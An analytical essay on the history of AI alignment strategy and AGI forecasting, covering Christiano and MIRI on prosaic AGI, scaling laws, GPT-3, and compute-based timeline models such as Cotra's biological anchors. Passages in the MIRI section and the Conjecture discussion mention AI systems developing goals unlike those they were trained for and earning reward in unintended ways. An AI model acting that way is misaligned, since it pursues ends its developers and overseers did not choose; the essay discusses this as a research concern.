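Even if alignment research can start early, starting early may be inefficient. Toby Ord (2014) calls this problem nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that a different part of the problem was more important, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

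The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in a 2019 interview, which Rohin Shah summarised in the *Alignment Newsletter*. Hanson thought that about a hundred people should pay attention to AI risk, and that most other effort should wait for a clear problem or a concrete design. He also expected intelligence to consist of many separate tools that people would take centuries to find. If he was right, researchers in the 2010s had no concrete design to study, but if AGI is prosaic, they had at least a short list of candidates.

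Christiano put an upper limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting to learn which design on the list was the right one. In the extreme case, every design needs a completely different approach to alignment. If the most likely design has probability p, an hour spent on it now is useful with probability p, while an hour spent after the design is known is certain to be on the right one. Knowing the design in advance therefore makes an hour of research at most 1/p times as valuable. If p is 0.25, the gain is at most fourfold, and it is smaller if some of the work carries over between designs. Christiano did not expect p to be tiny, because the details most likely to matter were large-scale choices of architecture, and there were not many of those.

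A commenter thought the formula should use the least likely design. If researchers divide their effort in proportion to the probabilities, and the correct design is one they had given 5%, then only a twentieth of their effort was useful, and knowing the design would have made them 20 times as fast. Christiano replied that he meant the expected value of one more hour spent on the best bet, but agreed that an unlucky researcher could lose far more than the bound suggests.

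The bound also assumes that AGI will be prosaic. If that has only a 10% chance of being true, and the work is useless otherwise, then p falls to 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and waiting could make each hour up to 40 times as valuable, which is more than Ord's factor of ten. The case for starting early therefore depends more on how likely prosaic AGI is, and on how much of the work would apply to other kinds of AGI, than on the number of prosaic designs.

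### Christiano's estimates in 2016

Christiano put the probability of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data had done surprisingly well against methods that require an understanding of how to think. Richard Sutton called this pattern "the bitter lesson" in 2019. Christiano also expected an AGI built on a new idea to still use many of the same techniques, and so share many of the same alignment problems. This is his answer to the 40-fold figure, but he did not estimate how much of the alignment work would carry over.

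If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years (by 2026 to 2036). He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. He reasoned that if AI came later, many other people would have worked on the problem by then, so one more hour would add less.

The tenfold figure gives early AGI a lot of weight even for someone who thinks it unlikely. If the chance of AGI within 15 years is 20%, the early scenarios contribute 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of value per hour of work, and the late ones contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. About 71% of the value of the work then comes from the early scenarios. Christiano thought AGI was much more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, so prosaic AGI deserved more attention than its overall probability would suggest.

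In 2019, most people who took the scenario seriously did not expect it. Adam Gleave, another researcher interviewed that year, gave a 10 to 20% chance that AGI would come from small variations on existing techniques with vastly more data and compute. Shah put the chance at about 30%.

### MIRI's reply: AGI without understanding is the dangerous case

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, had also worked on aligning machine learning systems. MIRI's *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"* (2016) announced an agenda with questions such as how to train a system to act in ways that human overseers can assess, and how to discourage it from causing large side effects. But some MIRI researchers thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They thought that aligned AI would most likely require a much deeper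 understanding of intelligence, and that humanity would be in serious trouble if AGI arrived without it.

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, accepted in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that people could reach AGI without understanding it, since evolution had produced intelligence through small improvements and without any plan. This alarmed him because natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but the humans it produced want things that merely used to go along with having descendants, and many now use birth control. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce its errors, might likewise produce a system whose goals differ from the ones it was trained to pursue. If AGI is easy to reach in this way, developers may have it before they know how to give it the goals they intend.

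MIRI's researchers also thought that progress in machine learning would not supply the missing understanding, because developers can train a network to do a task without learning how it is done. If a neural network learned to guess which mathematical statements are true, its developers still would not know how anyone should reason about a statement that they can neither prove nor disprove. By contrast, a chess program that searches through moves and countermoves follows a method that its programmers understand, so they can explain why it chose a move.

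Soares wanted an alternative to gradient descent that was as broadly applicable but transparent from the beginning. He did not expect it to match machine learning any time soon at ordinary tasks such as recognizing pictures of cats. He called the immediate aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but students today are not because later mathematicians developed better concepts. Soares said he was still confused about what "optimization" and "aiming" meant for an AI.

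Christiano and MIRI therefore agreed that people could build AGI without learning much about alignment, but disagreed about whether anyone could align a system without first understanding intelligence as deeply as MIRI wanted.

### How hard it is to show that a problem cannot be solved

Christiano answered that nobody should be confident that aligning prosaic AGI is infeasible, because showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, just as showing that a computer system cannot be hacked requires ruling out every possible attack. MIRI's arguments fell far short of that standard. If alignment did turn out to be infeasible, it would be very important to know, because developers could not catch up on alignment after building AGI and would have to agree not to build it.

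Christiano added in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019) that even failed attempts to solve alignment would be useful. A failure would show which parts of the problem were hard, and a clear argument that trial and error could not work would persuade many more people to hold back. He also doubted the comparison with evolution, because he thought people could, if they tried, breed animals that were somewhat smarter than humans but still friendly and docile. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance.

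This optimism came partly from his experience with algorithms. He thought most cleanly stated problems turn out to be either impossible or solvable with a moderate amount of work, with factoring large numbers a possible exception. Shah accepted the pattern but doubted that alignment fits it, because nobody has a formal statement of the problem that avoids intuitive notions such as "trying to do something". This objection seems right. Soares similarly thought that stating the problem precisely was half the work and that nobody had yet done it.

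Wei Dai, a computer scientist who was more pessimistic than either side, argued that aligned systems would probably take much longer to build than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons. He thought researchers were unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody could build an efficient aligned AI, since such AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs. Christiano's answer counters the claim that alignment is impossible, but MIRI's conclusion about danger depends only on the weaker claim that solving alignment takes longer than building AGI.

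### Research that extra people cannot speed up

Yudkowsky (2013) had already given a reason to expect this in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*. He argued that work on safe AI depends more on mathematics and insight, while people can build unsafe AI by putting together many separate pieces. Many people can look for pieces at the same time, but an insight often has to wait for an earlier one. He therefore thought slower economic growth might be good news, since it would give safety research more time. A commenter objected that institutions such as peer review already help many people share work that would otherwise have to happen in sequence.

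Soares later made the argument precise with a toy model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of those, 900 can be split into five-year projects that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 are four projects that each take one person 25 years, and adding people doesn't make them faster.

If W is the total work in person-years, N is the number of researchers and S is the length of the longest project in years, the research takes at least as long as the larger of W/N and S. Suppose W is 1,000, including four projects that each take one researcher 25 years. With 20 researchers, W/N is 50 years, so hiring more people helps a great deal. With 40, the research takes 25 years, as four researchers do the long projects and the other 36 do five short projects each. Adding more people doesn't shorten this, so 4,000 researchers would also need 25 years. If AGI is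 26 years away, they finish a year early. If somebody brings AGI forward by two years, all four long projects are incomplete when it arrives, even if the other 900 person-years of work are done.

Soares expected that many people could share most of the experimental work on existing systems, but that theoretical work would be mostly sequential. His examples of sequential work were general relativity, which he thought needed years of one person's concentrated thought, and fields of mathematics that advanced only when a new generation replaced its teachers' concepts. If he is right, early AGI hurts theoretical work more than experimental work, because developers can make up for lost years of experiments by hiring people and buying computers.

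However, the conclusion depends on the assumed 25 years. Ord counted the need to do research in sequence as a reason to start early, but he was less certain of it than of any other factor, and the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most. Developers might be able to wait that long. In a discussion with Conjecture, an AI safety company, in December 2022, Christiano predicted that concern about risk would delay AI by three to six months if the signs of danger were significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical bad case. A two-year delay could give a two-year project time to finish, but it would barely help a project that still needed 20 years.

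Experiments might also shorten the conceptual work. In the same discussion, Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour argued that people are bad at agreeing about abstract ideas and at breaking them into testable parts. Christiano replied that researchers could almost certainly study some of the main dangers in the laboratory beforehand, including systems that earn reward in ways their developers did not intend. To the extent that he is right, some problems that look conceptual will become experimental once researchers have capable enough models.

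AI systems might eventually do the sequential work faster than people can. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that automated researchers would also face limits on parallel work, but that each copy could become a better researcher much faster than a human can. This would help alignment only if people could tell whether the AI's conceptual work was correct, which is hard when nobody has agreed on what a solution looks like.

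One reader asked Soares whether building AGI involves long sequential projects of its own. If AGI needs deep new ideas, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen believes, its developers also have to wait for insights that more money won't produce any sooner, and alignment researchers can use those years. But if AGI doesn't need such ideas, most of the remaining work is buying chips, collecting data and running experiments, which a rich company can do all at once. So the assumption that allowed Christiano to start work on alignment in 2016 also makes it less likely that the slowest parts of that work will be finished in time.

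## 2020: GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

Christiano's case for prosaic AGI rested partly on the trend towards methods that rely on computation. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) traced this trend through 70 years of AI research. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game. The same happened in computer Go two decades later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract.

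Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have as much computation as they have now. With a fixed amount, building in expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, so it helps at first. A few years later computation is much cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes the one built on expert knowledge.

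This does not show that AGI is easy in ideas. Sutton said researchers should look for methods based on search and learning, but not that they already had all the methods they needed. He has since questioned whether language models are an example of his lesson. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

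### Kaplan's scaling laws

Ten months after Sutton's essay, which contained no measurements, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published many in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained a large number of Transformers (the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models) on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The networks ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are short words or pieces of words averaging about 4.3 characters.

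The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were plentiful. Loss is in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and compute is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

| What limits the model | Fitted loss | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% lower loss |
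| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6% lower loss |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3% lower loss |

The details of the network's shape hardly mattered. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. But the architecture did matter. LSTMs, which are older than Transformers, predicted the first tokens of a passage equally well but fell behind on later ones. This fits the strong scaling hypothesis, which starts from a scalable architecture.

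Developers could use the scaling laws to predict the result of a training run costing millions of dollars, but nobody knew why the laws held. Kaplan and colleagues called the laws for model size and compute "especially mysterious", and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear.

The laws also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much data. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, but the advice was wrong. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that models should be trained on far more data for their size, and in May of that year Branwen's follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, described the largest existing models as undertrained. The mistake wasted a lot of compute, but correcting it required better measurements and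 no new idea about intelligence.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., May 2020) introduced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's.

At the time, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3's users could instead put between 10 and 100 examples in the prompt, the text that the model is asked to continue, and it would often do the next one correctly without any change to its parameters. In one test, GPT-3 had to recover words that had stray characters between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred.

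OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, and no part of its design was meant to make it learn from examples in its prompt. The team was not completely surprised that it could, since GPT-2 had shown a weak form of the ability and Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to test whether it would grow with scale. It grew faster than performance without examples, so the largest model gained the most from them.

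Arithmetic improved even more abruptly. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition correctly and 80% of three-digit ones, while the next largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, got only half of the two-digit additions right. The team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

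GPT-3 also had odd weaknesses. It could almost never reverse the letters of a word, and it did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Branwen blamed some of the failures on tokenization, which gives the model text in chunks rather than as individual letters or digits. Writing long numbers with commas noticeably improved its addition.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training. If it only recognises tasks, the result is better evidence of the internet's breadth than of general intelligence. The scrambled-word results are some evidence of real learning, since few web pages contain anything like the task and the model could hardly do it without examples.

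Branwen recalls a consensus among researchers in May 2020 that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, with moderate gains on standard tests for an absurd amount of computation. Within half a year, the paper had won a best paper award and people were saying that the result had been obvious.

### What the fitted law implies

The fitted law for GPT-3 is L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so its predicted loss is about 1.73. Halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.048), or about 1.9 million, times as much compute. (Branwen's figure of 2.2 million comes from rounding half of 1.73 down to 0.86.) The costs below are based on an assumed $5 million for GPT-3's compute and on the assumption that prices stay at their 2020 level.

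| Compute compared with GPT-3 | Petaflop/s-days | Predicted loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,640 | 1.73 | $5 million |
| 1,000 | 3.64 million | 1.24 | $5 billion |
| 1.9 million | 6.8 billion | 0.87 | $9 trillion |

Every row uses the same method and requires the same ideas. A large company could have paid for the second row in 2020, but no country could reasonably have paid for the third. If AGI required the loss in the third row, it would have been conceptually easy but unaffordable until computation became much cheaper.

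The law cannot hold indefinitely, because it predicts a loss that approaches zero and text is never perfectly predictable. Many sentences have several equally good continuations, and no model, however capable, can reliably predict which one the writer chose. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss on images and video levelled off towards a constant, but they could not yet estimate the constant for language. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that Hoffmann's later formula has separate terms for the unpredictability of the text, the limited size of the model and limited training. Scaling shrinks only the last two. If the first is larger than 0.87 nats, no model can halve GPT-3's loss.

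Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their own laws should fail. If data grows as slowly as they thought it should, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two laws cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats, though the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 was already close to that point and had departed from the trend only slightly, if at all. The compute in the second row of the table is about 360 times that at the crossing point.

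### Did GPT-3 halve the loss?

*The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concludes that GPT-3 halved it. These figures appear to be in different units. GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 10, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Branwen took the base-2 logarithm of this to get 3.3 bits. But the formula that gives 1.73 is in nats, as Henighan and colleagues state when they list the same law. In nats, GPT-2's loss is ln 10, or 2.30, which is also what Kaplan's law for model size gives for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

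From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73, or by about 25%. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different text. GPT-2's is for WebText, the linked web pages on which OpenAI trained it, while GPT-3's is for a sample of its own more varied training data.

GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 by very different amounts on two tests. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of older text, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5, which lowers the loss by 16%. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, perplexity fell from 8.6 to 3.0, which halves the loss. LAMBADA's passages are chosen to make the answer depend on the whole paragraph, so GPT-3's largest gains may have been on predictions that depend most on context.

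The correction makes Branwen's argument somewhat stronger. Branwen asked what another 30% fall in loss would bring if a 50% fall had brought so many new abilities. On the corrected figures, the new abilities came with a fall of only about 25%, and a thousand times more compute would lower the loss by a further 28%. The next fall would be slightly larger than the last, whereas Branwen had thought it would be smaller. However, nobody knew whether equal falls in loss bring equal gains in ability.

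### Why predicting text might require reasoning

Branwen's explanation of why scaling works begins with the order in which a model learns. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they can pass for human writing for a few lines. These figures are illustrative and come from Branwen's experience with small models that predict one character at a time.

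The remaining errors are failures of logic or knowledge of the world, such as when a person who was alive is dead ten sentences later, or ice cream melts in the freezer. The model can no longer improve much by learning spelling or common phrases, so to predict better it has to keep track of what has happened, what causes what, and what the people in the text want. People used logic and knowledge of the world to write the text, so a model that predicted it as well as possible would need both too.

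These errors have very little effect on the average loss. Suppose a sentence of 73 characters is about a woman, and a model guesses at random between "he" and "she". Guessing adds one bit of loss, or only 0.014 bits per character, yet any reader would notice a wrong guess. Contradictions between distant sentences are rarer still, and Branwen estimates that they add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. On this account, the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable. Branwen compares them to decisions in a human life. Nearly everyone is good at picking up a cup, but one bad choice among millions can put a person in prison.

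Experiments with images give this some support. Henighan and colleagues trained networks to generate small pictures, then trained them further to classify pictures. Larger networks kept getting better at classification even when they had almost stopped getting better at generation. So, at least for images, a model can learn something useful while its generation loss hardly improves.

But the argument shows only that a small part of the loss can depend on an important ability, not that most of the remaining loss depends on reasoning. The rest could come largely from obscure facts. Branwen listed this as one way the approach might have failed, with a model absorbing more and more facts without ever learning to think. Later critics disputed the link between loss and ability more broadly.

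Branwen also puts human prediction of text at about 0.7 bits per character, and asks how anyone could deny that a model below this level understands everything. GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, or 0.58 bits per character at 4.3 characters per token. By this crude conversion GPT-3 was already below this level, although it could not tell whether a word was used in the same sense twice. GPT-3 may not really have been the better predictor, because the human and machine figures come from different text and estimates for people range from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The threshold is not much use until somebody measures people and models on the same text.

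### Why larger networks might prefer general rules

A model could lower its loss by memorising, so Branwen also had to explain why it would learn rules instead. He proposed that a large network contains a vast number of smaller models that account for the data in different ways. Models that memorise are the fastest for the network to learn, because "neural nets are lazy". A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space needed to represent the procedure for addition. But the internet contains far more sums than that, and a memorised table has to keep growing while the procedure stays the same size. With enough data, the part of the network that adds is the most compact part that predicts sums correctly.

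Learning from examples would emerge in the same way. When the training text contains many slightly different tasks, learning how to pick up a task is more efficient than learning each one separately. GPT-2 may have been too small or trained too little for this to happen.

The explanation fits GPT-3's sudden success at addition, and Branwen cited a similar result from video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of a game learned those levels individually and did worse on others, while agents trained on thousands began to do well on levels they had never seen. The variety of the data made the difference, so a larger network alone might not be enough. Branwen offered the explanation as a suggestion about questions that researchers were still debating.

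Other evidence is less favourable. Henighan and colleagues also trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only as much as their better scores on ordinary problems would predict, so increasing size brought no extra ability to generalise.

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical post, argues that neural networks mostly fill in the gaps between their training examples and rarely discover the underlying rule. It cites an experiment by Springer and Kenyon on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple fixed rules. They trained a small network that could represent the rules exactly on more than a million examples. The smallest version could not learn to predict even two steps ahead, while versions with many more parameters than the task needed did better. This illustrates why "easy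 in ideas" and "easy to find" are separate claims, since the network could represent the solution but training did not find it. It also supports part of Branwen's account, because extra parameters made the solution easier to find.

### The doubts that GPT-3 removed and those it left

Branwen had known the argument about prediction for years but had never found it convincing, because a proof that perfect prediction requires intelligence doesn't show whether a real training run will ever get close enough. Many arguments of this type have the same problem. Theorists have described several methods that can solve any problem in principle. One is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Another is provably the fastest possible algorithm for all problems, apart from a constant factor so large that running it would take a computer bigger than the universe.

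GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it worked at a cost of only a few million dollars. The case for the scaling hypothesis therefore rests on experimental results, which the theory may explain. That case can be no stronger than the evidence that the results will continue.

In his essay, Branwen asks whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that these abilities would appear where they did, and answers, "Not that I know of." Half a year later, almost no researcher had been willing to say in public which abilities a model ten times larger would have. Kaplan and colleagues had expected this difficulty and compared it to the economy, where smooth overall growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

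GPT-3's arithmetic shows that a model's loss can be a poor guide to its abilities. The models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about 13.5 times the compute. The fitted law predicts that this lowers the loss by about 12%. A developer in 2020 could have predicted that figure fairly accurately, but not that two-digit addition would go from half right to entirely right. Predicting when models will reach a certain loss is therefore not enough to predict when AGI will arrive. This also matters for alignment, because developers may find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.

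### OpenAI's bet and DeepMind's plan

Branwen used the strong and weak scaling hypotheses to explain why OpenAI had built GPT-3 and DeepMind had not, even though DeepMind had more money and researchers. This is an outsider's account, and neither company had published the position that Branwen attributed to it.

On this account, DeepMind was following the weak hypothesis and working through the brain's main functions, including memory, exploration, planning and learning how to learn. Compute was important partly because it helped researchers search for the algorithm behind each function. DeepMind did not think humans had a special ingredient, and it expected a human-level machine to be mostly a larger version of one with the general intelligence of a rat. Branwen guessed that this would take another decade or two.

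OpenAI could not win that race, so it bet that the strong hypothesis was true. Better models would bring in money for more compute. Branwen thought competitors could copy this approach fairly easily and lacked only the conviction that it would work.

Only the strong hypothesis implies that AGI is conceptually easy, because AGI would then require just one discovery, an architecture that scales. By 2020 the Transformer seemed to be such an architecture. If the weak hypothesis is true, researchers still have to discover an unknown number of algorithms, so the date of AGI depends on the pace of research as well as the price of chips.

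GPT-3 supported the strong hypothesis in one respect. Learning how to learn was one of the functions DeepMind was trying to reproduce, and GPT-3 acquired a form of it from predicting text. But a supporter of the weak hypothesis could reply that OpenAI had built one very good part. For example, GPT-3 had no lasting memory, so it lost whatever it learned from a prompt when the prompt ended. Sutton made a similar objection in 2025, arguing that a system has to keep learning from the consequences of its own actions.

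The two hypotheses also differ in how well developers would understand the AGI they build. Developers who assemble a mind from parts know what each part is for, and Branwen expected few surprises on that route until the final assembly. Under the strong hypothesis, developers would build AGI without understanding it, which is the case that worried MIRI.

Both camps have since changed their positions. By May 2022 Branwen counted DeepMind among the organisations prioritising scaling. Ilya Sutskever, whom Branwen had named as one of the believers in the scaling hypothesis at OpenAI, left in 2024 to found another company. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he now describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects the years from 2026 to be an age of research.

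## 2020 to 2026: turning required compute into dates for AGI

If the ideas for AGI already exist and only compute is missing, its date depends on how much more compute it needs and how fast the supply grows. Forecasters usually count both in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

years until AGI = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The compute used in the largest training runs grew roughly fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a gap of three orders of magnitude takes about 5 years to close, and a gap of nine takes about 15.

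Better methods can close the gap too. If they cut the compute needed for a given performance sixfold every year, the combined gain from physical compute and better methods is 24-fold a year, or 1.38 orders of magnitude, and the gap of nine orders closes in 6.5 years. Forecasters call this combination "effective compute".

The sixfold gains come from new ideas and supply more than half of the progress in this example. Most of these ideas are small, such as a cleaner dataset or a better training schedule, so they do not contradict the claim that no basic idea is missing. But a forecast of 6.5 years depends on researchers continuing to find them at the same rate, as well as on more compute.

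### Gaps of four to twelve orders

Both of Branwen's dates from 2020 come from this formula. The gap of 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute is 6.3 orders of magnitude, which closes by 2027 if compute keeps growing by 1.06 orders a year. The 2038 date assumes waiting for the price to fall by four orders, at 0.23 orders a year.

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated the cost of training an AGI from the size of the model. He assumed for the sake of argument that scale was enough, and took AGI to mean a system that could replace people in many remote jobs. He guessed that it would need at least 10 to 100 trillion parameters. A model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data, so it costs a hundred times as much to train. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, this gives $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion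 for 100 trillion. Barak thought that a system costing more than $100 billion might never be built, and that limit falls within his range of estimates.

He also estimated that, at 2022 prices, running the smaller model in place of one worker would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour, mostly because it would have to produce many words of reasoning and several attempts for each answer. The first AGI could therefore arrive years before AGI is cheaper than a person.

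The sceptic in Patel's *Will scaling work* puts the requirement much higher, at 10^35 FLOP for a model that could write a scientific paper. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which left a gap of between nine and ten orders of magnitude. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the gap closes around 2039. The sceptic worries mainly about data, because the amount of training text has to grow with the square root of compute. Closing the gap would take about 100,000 times as much text as seemed to be available.

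Patel's believer replies that developers could train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute before spending 1% of world GDP. Better hardware and methods might raise that to an effective 100 million times. This is still less than a tenth of the 10^35 FLOP that the sceptic thinks is needed, so the believer also has to think that less would be enough. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, algorithmic progress and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040.

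The table applies the same two growth rates to each estimate, counting from GPT-3 in mid-2020.

| Estimate of what AGI needs | Gap from GPT-3 (orders) | Date at fourfold growth | Date at 24-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak, 10 trillion parameters | 4 | 2027 | 2023 |
| Barak, 100 trillion parameters | 6 | 2030 | 2024 |
| Branwen, human error at predicting text | 6.3 | 2031 | 2025 |
| Patel's sceptic, 10^35 FLOP | 11.5 | 2039 | 2028 |

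Three of the dates in the last column have passed without AGI. Either those gaps were too small or effective compute grew more slowly than 24-fold a year, but the formula alone is not enough to determine which.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most detailed attempt to estimate the gap was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Since nobody knew, she divided her probability among six quantities taken from biology, which she called anchors.

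| Anchor | What it assumes training must match | Approximate FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 10^24, which Cotra then raised because machines learn less efficiently | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
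| Medium-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 10^35 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after weeks or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that even the highest of these would not be enough.

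The three neural network anchors get most of the probability weight. Suppose a brain-sized network takes 10^16 operations to run for one second and needs about 5 × 10^14 training examples. If it must act for eight hours (about 30,000 seconds) before getting feedback, training takes 10^16 × 30,000 × 5 × 10^14, or about 10^35 operations. If feedback came after half a minute, training would take a thousandth as many. So the date depends heavily on whether a model can learn long tasks from short ones, and we can't infer that from the size of the brain.

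Cotra's median estimate of the required compute was about 10^35 FLOP, some 11.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years and better methods to halve the requirement every two or three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to rise from a few million dollars to 1% of US GDP. These trends add up to about twelve orders of magnitude by 2050, so her median date was close to 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

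### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no such calculation can give a date. A brain and an AGI would use computation differently, so we can infer almost nothing about how much an AGI needs from how much a brain uses. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

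The compute needed depends on the algorithm, and Yudkowsky expected AGI to use one that nobody had yet invented. Cotra modeled better algorithms as a smooth trend that halves the required compute every few years, but a new approach might cut it by many orders of magnitude at once. Moravec's forecasts had the same weakness, since they did not specify a program. Yudkowsky still expected AGI sooner than Cotra did.

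Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors mainly to bound how late transformative AI could arrive. If existing methods would produce it with some very large amount of compute, and that amount will be affordable this century, then a new algorithm can only bring the date forward. This is a good answer if existing methods would work at that scale. But the highest anchor is based on the computation done by evolution, which may also have needed extraordinary luck.

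Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, had suggested a way to keep the formula without relying on biology. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he asked what researchers could have built in 2020 with a trillion times as much compute, and described several projects, including an enormous language model and an artificial evolution. He thought it very likely that at least one would succeed. People can dispute this estimate of the gap one project at a time. It also implies short timelines, because someone who is nearly sure that twelve orders of magnitude are enough, and has no reason to think the last few are crucial, should see a substantial chance that six are enough.

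Yudkowsky's objection therefore mainly undermines the median. Someone convinced that today's methods would work at some scale can still use the formula to estimate the latest date for AGI, but not the most likely date.

### If the ideas arrive after the compute

The formula also assumes that developers are already using as much compute as they can. If they are missing an idea, compute keeps accumulating while they look for it, which forecasters call a hardware overhang.

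Suppose that AGI takes 10^27 FLOP to train and that nobody finds the right method until six years after developers can afford that much compute. If the amount they can afford grows fourfold each year, they will then have about 4,000 times as much as they need. A training run that would have taken 100 days could, in principle, take about half an hour, and they could soon train a far larger model. They could also run many more copies. A computer that performs 10^27 operations in 100 days could run about a million copies of a mind that needs Moravec's 10^14 operations a second, and one 4,000 times as powerful could run almost five billion.

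Without an overhang, the first AGI would probably be slow and expensive, and alignment researchers would have weaker versions to study first. A large overhang could remove most of that warning. Steven Byrnes expects an extreme case of this, in which AGI arrives abruptly.

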